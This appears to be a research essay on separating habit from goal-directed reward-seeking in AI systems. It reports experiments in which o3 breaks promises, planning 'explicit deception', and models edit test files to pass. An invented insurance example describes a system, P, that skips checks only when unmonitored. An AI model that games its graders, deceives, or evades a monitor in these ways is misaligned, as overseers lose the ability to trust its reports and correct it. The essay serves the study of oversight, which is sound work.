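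4. Make approval random, tell the model so, and change the overseer's stated preferences again. If the model was writing for approval, the new preferences should no longer make a difference.

If a model only has a habit of writing long reports, it will keep writing them at the third step. If it instead adds sources at the third step and ignores the overseer's preferences at the fourth, it is adapting to the effects of its reports.

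Similar reasoning can separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. The mouse cares where it ends up only because of the cheese, so it would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. A tester could likewise make the overseer's approval irrelevant to whether the factory kept the model in service. If the model then stopped writing for approval, it had probably pursued approval as a way of staying in service.

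The language model is a harder case than the thermostat because developers normally don't change its numerical weights after release. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent by itself, because it is frozen after training. They attribute the agency to the training process. But a frozen language model can read a notice about the new rule and write differently as a result. One could say either that it has adopted a new policy or that it is following the same policy with the notice as another input.

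*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes Kenton and colleagues' test for relying on a distinction between ordinary variables and the "mechanisms" that govern them without defining what makes something a mechanism. As a result, the same system can count as an agent in one description and not in another. The paper also describes their algorithm as theoretical rather than something researchers can apply in practice.

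A safety tester can tolerate the first problem, because the tester needs to know whether the factory's reports will change after the notice, and they change whichever description is correct. The more serious, practical problem is that a model that represents its overseers may suspect that a notice about new rules is part of a test.

### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* describes two ways to find out how a model would behave in different circumstances. Researchers can look inside the model for the condition its behavior depends on, or they can create those circumstances and watch what it does. When the circumstances concern oversight, creating them usually means changing what the model *believes* about its oversight.

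Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took the second way in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on invented news articles, company memos, textbooks and other documents, about 9,200 for each copy. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one style of code and the company's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's documents swap the two styles. Neither set describes how an AI responds, so the copies had no behavior to imitate.

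The researchers needed two parties with opposite wishes because testing a single party's preference gave ambiguous results. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favored a certain style. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = (rate of a behavior when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't) − (rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

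A model with a fixed habit would have a gap of about zero, because both copies would have the same habit, while a model that follows its grader would have a large positive gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of o3's capability training, the period before safety training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They began with harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or an invented European regulation. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to whatever it had read.

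In a test of a more consequential choice, a supervisor asks the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, which the model needs to complete its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases. Another test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern.

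They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to edit the files that test their code. The table gives the gap in the grader's favor, in percentage points.

| Model | Choice | Early or original version | Late or cheating version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Break a promise or keep it | 16 | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Style of code | 33 | 86 |
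| Kimi K2.5 | Style of code | 2 | 15 |

The invented documents never mentioned editing test files. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit test files, there would be no reason to expect its choice of coding style to depend more on the grader than before. It had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

Kimi learned to cheat in the same way, but its gap stayed small. Redwood's researchers had independently formed the impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less strongly. It looks as if Kimi cheats mainly from habit, while the other model cheats to win the grader's approval. But the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, and Kimi comes from a different company, so its gap may be small because it had less reason to care about them.

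A smaller experiment also suggests flexible pursuit of a goal. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model could exploit a hint about how its answers would be graded. It used the hint when the label was "reward" and, increasingly during training, when it was "score" or "grade", but not when it was "cost" or "loss". A fixed habit of using any conspicuous hint would have produced the same behavior under every label.

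### How metagaming clouds the results

Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into their models because models tended to see through simpler experiments. When a prompt explicitly said that the user and the grader wanted different things, one model chose what the user wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward it for that. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. A tester who looked only at the choices would have concluded that both models were indifferent to their graders.

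Training a model to hold the beliefs does not stop it from thinking about tests. In one transcript, the late version of o3 recalled from the documents that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It considered whether the task might be a test of honesty, but decided the grader would only run the code. It then made the promise and planned to break it, describing this as "explicit deception". The 87% figure therefore measures what the model does when it may well think a grader will score it. We can't learn from the experiment how the same model would treat a promise in a job it took to be ungraded, which is the kind of situation the programmer on LessWrong was describing.

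Developers also cannot use metagaming to measure whether a model pursues reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model can reason about its overseers and then ignore what they reward or act against it. A model can also follow a grader that is part of the given task without reasoning about anything outside that task.

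The method has other weaknesses. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please users, the method wrongly showed a slight preference for the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They offer reasons why that training may not have fully worked, but a developer testing an unfamiliar model would lack this background. If the method finds no gap, the model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may have failed to change its beliefs. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run of an older model.

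Even so, the experiments support Schoen's claim for coding tasks like these. They don't refute the programmer's claim about verbal tics, which nobody has tested in this way. It is also unclear whether fixed habits or pursued goals will become more common. A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post about how reward-seeking emerges, thinks varied training may favor reasoning about reward because such reasoning helps in every kind of task. But the commenter also thinks drives specific to each kind of task might be easier to learn.

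### Two systems and a new monitor

An invented example shows how the difference could affect an overseer. An insurance company uses two AI systems, H and P, to settle claims for damaged luggage. Each claim includes photographs, which take time to examine. The company marks some claims for audit, and for those, a monitoring program checks whether the system opened the photographs.

Both systems open the photographs for every marked claim. They skip the photographs for the 40% of unmarked claims whose written form looks complete, so both pass the same test and have an oversight gap of 40 percentage points. Both can also describe the monitor correctly when asked. But H skips photographs out of habit, because training rewarded speed on unmarked claims, while P skips them because it represents doing so as a way to save time without getting caught.

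The company now replaces the monitor. It stops marking claims, and an examiner checks every claim over $500 after the system settles it. The company explains the change in the instructions both systems read. In the next month, each system settles 1,000 claims, 300 of them over $500, and complete forms are equally common among large and small claims.

H sees no audit marks, so it skips the photographs for 400 claims. The examiner finds 120 of those claims. H could have told the company exactly how the new check works, but its knowledge doesn't affect this habit, just as Fable's understanding of an annoyed user doesn't affect the phrases it uses.

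P opens the photographs for every claim over $500 and skips them for 280 smaller ones. The monthly report shows that H failed in 40% of the claims checked and P in none, so the company may well conclude that the new monitor has stopped P from skipping photographs.

| | H | P |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled without the photographs | 400 | 280 |
| Cases the examiner finds | 120 | 0 |
| Cases nobody finds | 280 | 280 |

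The number of undetected cases is the same this month, but the company now knows about H's problem and can fix it. It could add a software lock that prevents H from paying a claim until it opens the photographs. It could also retrain H on unmarked claims and then check a sample of small ones to see whether the habit is gone. H won't look for a way around either measure.

A lock is less useful against P, which could open the photographs and ignore them. If the company retrains P each time the examiner catches it, P may just learn more about the examiner. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's misbehavior may only update its beliefs about what is rewarded in particular settings, without changing its goal.

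The company can deter P, but not H. Suppose that skipping the photographs is worth 1 unit to whatever P is pursuing, that P loses 5 units if caught, and that the examiner now picks claims at random. If the examiner checks a share *r* of the claims, each skip is worth an average of 1 − 5*r* to P. At one claim in ten, P still gains 0.5 on average. At one in four, it loses 0.25, so it should start opening the photographs as soon as it learns the new rate. H would keep skipping them whatever the rate, until somebody retrained it. Random checks are therefore useful with both systems, for restraining P and for measuring H.

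P is not always the more dangerous system. Meinke, who supervised the contrastive-belief research, says that in unfamiliar conditions a reward-seeker might behave very badly or perfectly well. If P believes it can't get away with anything, it may work more carefully than H. But its good behavior depends on the company's checks staying as good as P believes they are.

It would help to know which system is which before permanently changing the monitor, but the company can't tell from the old records. Similarly, in *Training Natural Schemers*, the Kimi model and its control both had a gap in the sales job before further training widened one gap and tended to close the other. The company could announce a different check for one week and see which system adapts.

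Whether that would expose P depends on what it is pursuing. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* distinguishes between systems that care only about their score on the current task and those that also care about later tasks. The post argues that testers would probably notice the first kind, because it has nothing to lose by being withdrawn and so won't hide its behavior to stay in service. A system that cares about later tasks may evade detection. If P were like that and suspected a trial, it could keep making H's mistakes for a week. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also expects different kinds of reward-seeker to lead to different outcomes, including different risks of a direct takeover, but presents these judgments as weakly held.

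H and P have the same knowledge of their overseer, the same test results and the same initial gap, but they need different predictions and different safeguards. So if "status" means whether a system has a habit or pursues a goal, the premise that status adds nothing once we know about the system's overseer model is false here. It was also false in the invented table of unequal risks.

### Habits and pursuits without agents

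People who call the classification question idle can accept all of this about H and P, because the example separates the systems by whether their behavior changes when the consequences change. "Habit" and "pursuit" are therefore functional terms, and using them requires no view about minds, living bodies or genuine agency. Højmark and colleagues similarly define reward-seeking as sensitivity to beliefs about the grader. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' test to define "functional agency". A system with functional agency must generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that representation changes. The definition is not meant as an account of experience.

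The difference between H and P may also be one of degree. One contributor to the LessWrong argument doubted whether "reflex" is a useful label, since brains also consist of simple reflexes, and more varied training would probably make a model's reflexes more sophisticated. If the insurance company tried ten different monitors, H might adapt to none, P to all ten, and another system to four. That third system wouldn't clearly belong with either H or P, and the company would do better to find out which four monitors it adapts to than to classify it.

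The boundary between a habit and a goal also depends on what we count as the system. Kenton and colleagues think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. H does not adapt to a new monitor by itself. But if a company retrains H after every failure, the two together might adapt over several months, as Volkswagen's emissions software did with its engineers' help, and end up with nearly as good a record as P.

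If the insurance company knew how H and P would respond to every change of monitor, penalty and instructions, it would no longer need the word "agent". But it has tried only one new monitor, so its best guide to how they will respond to the next one is whether they skip photographs out of habit or to get something.
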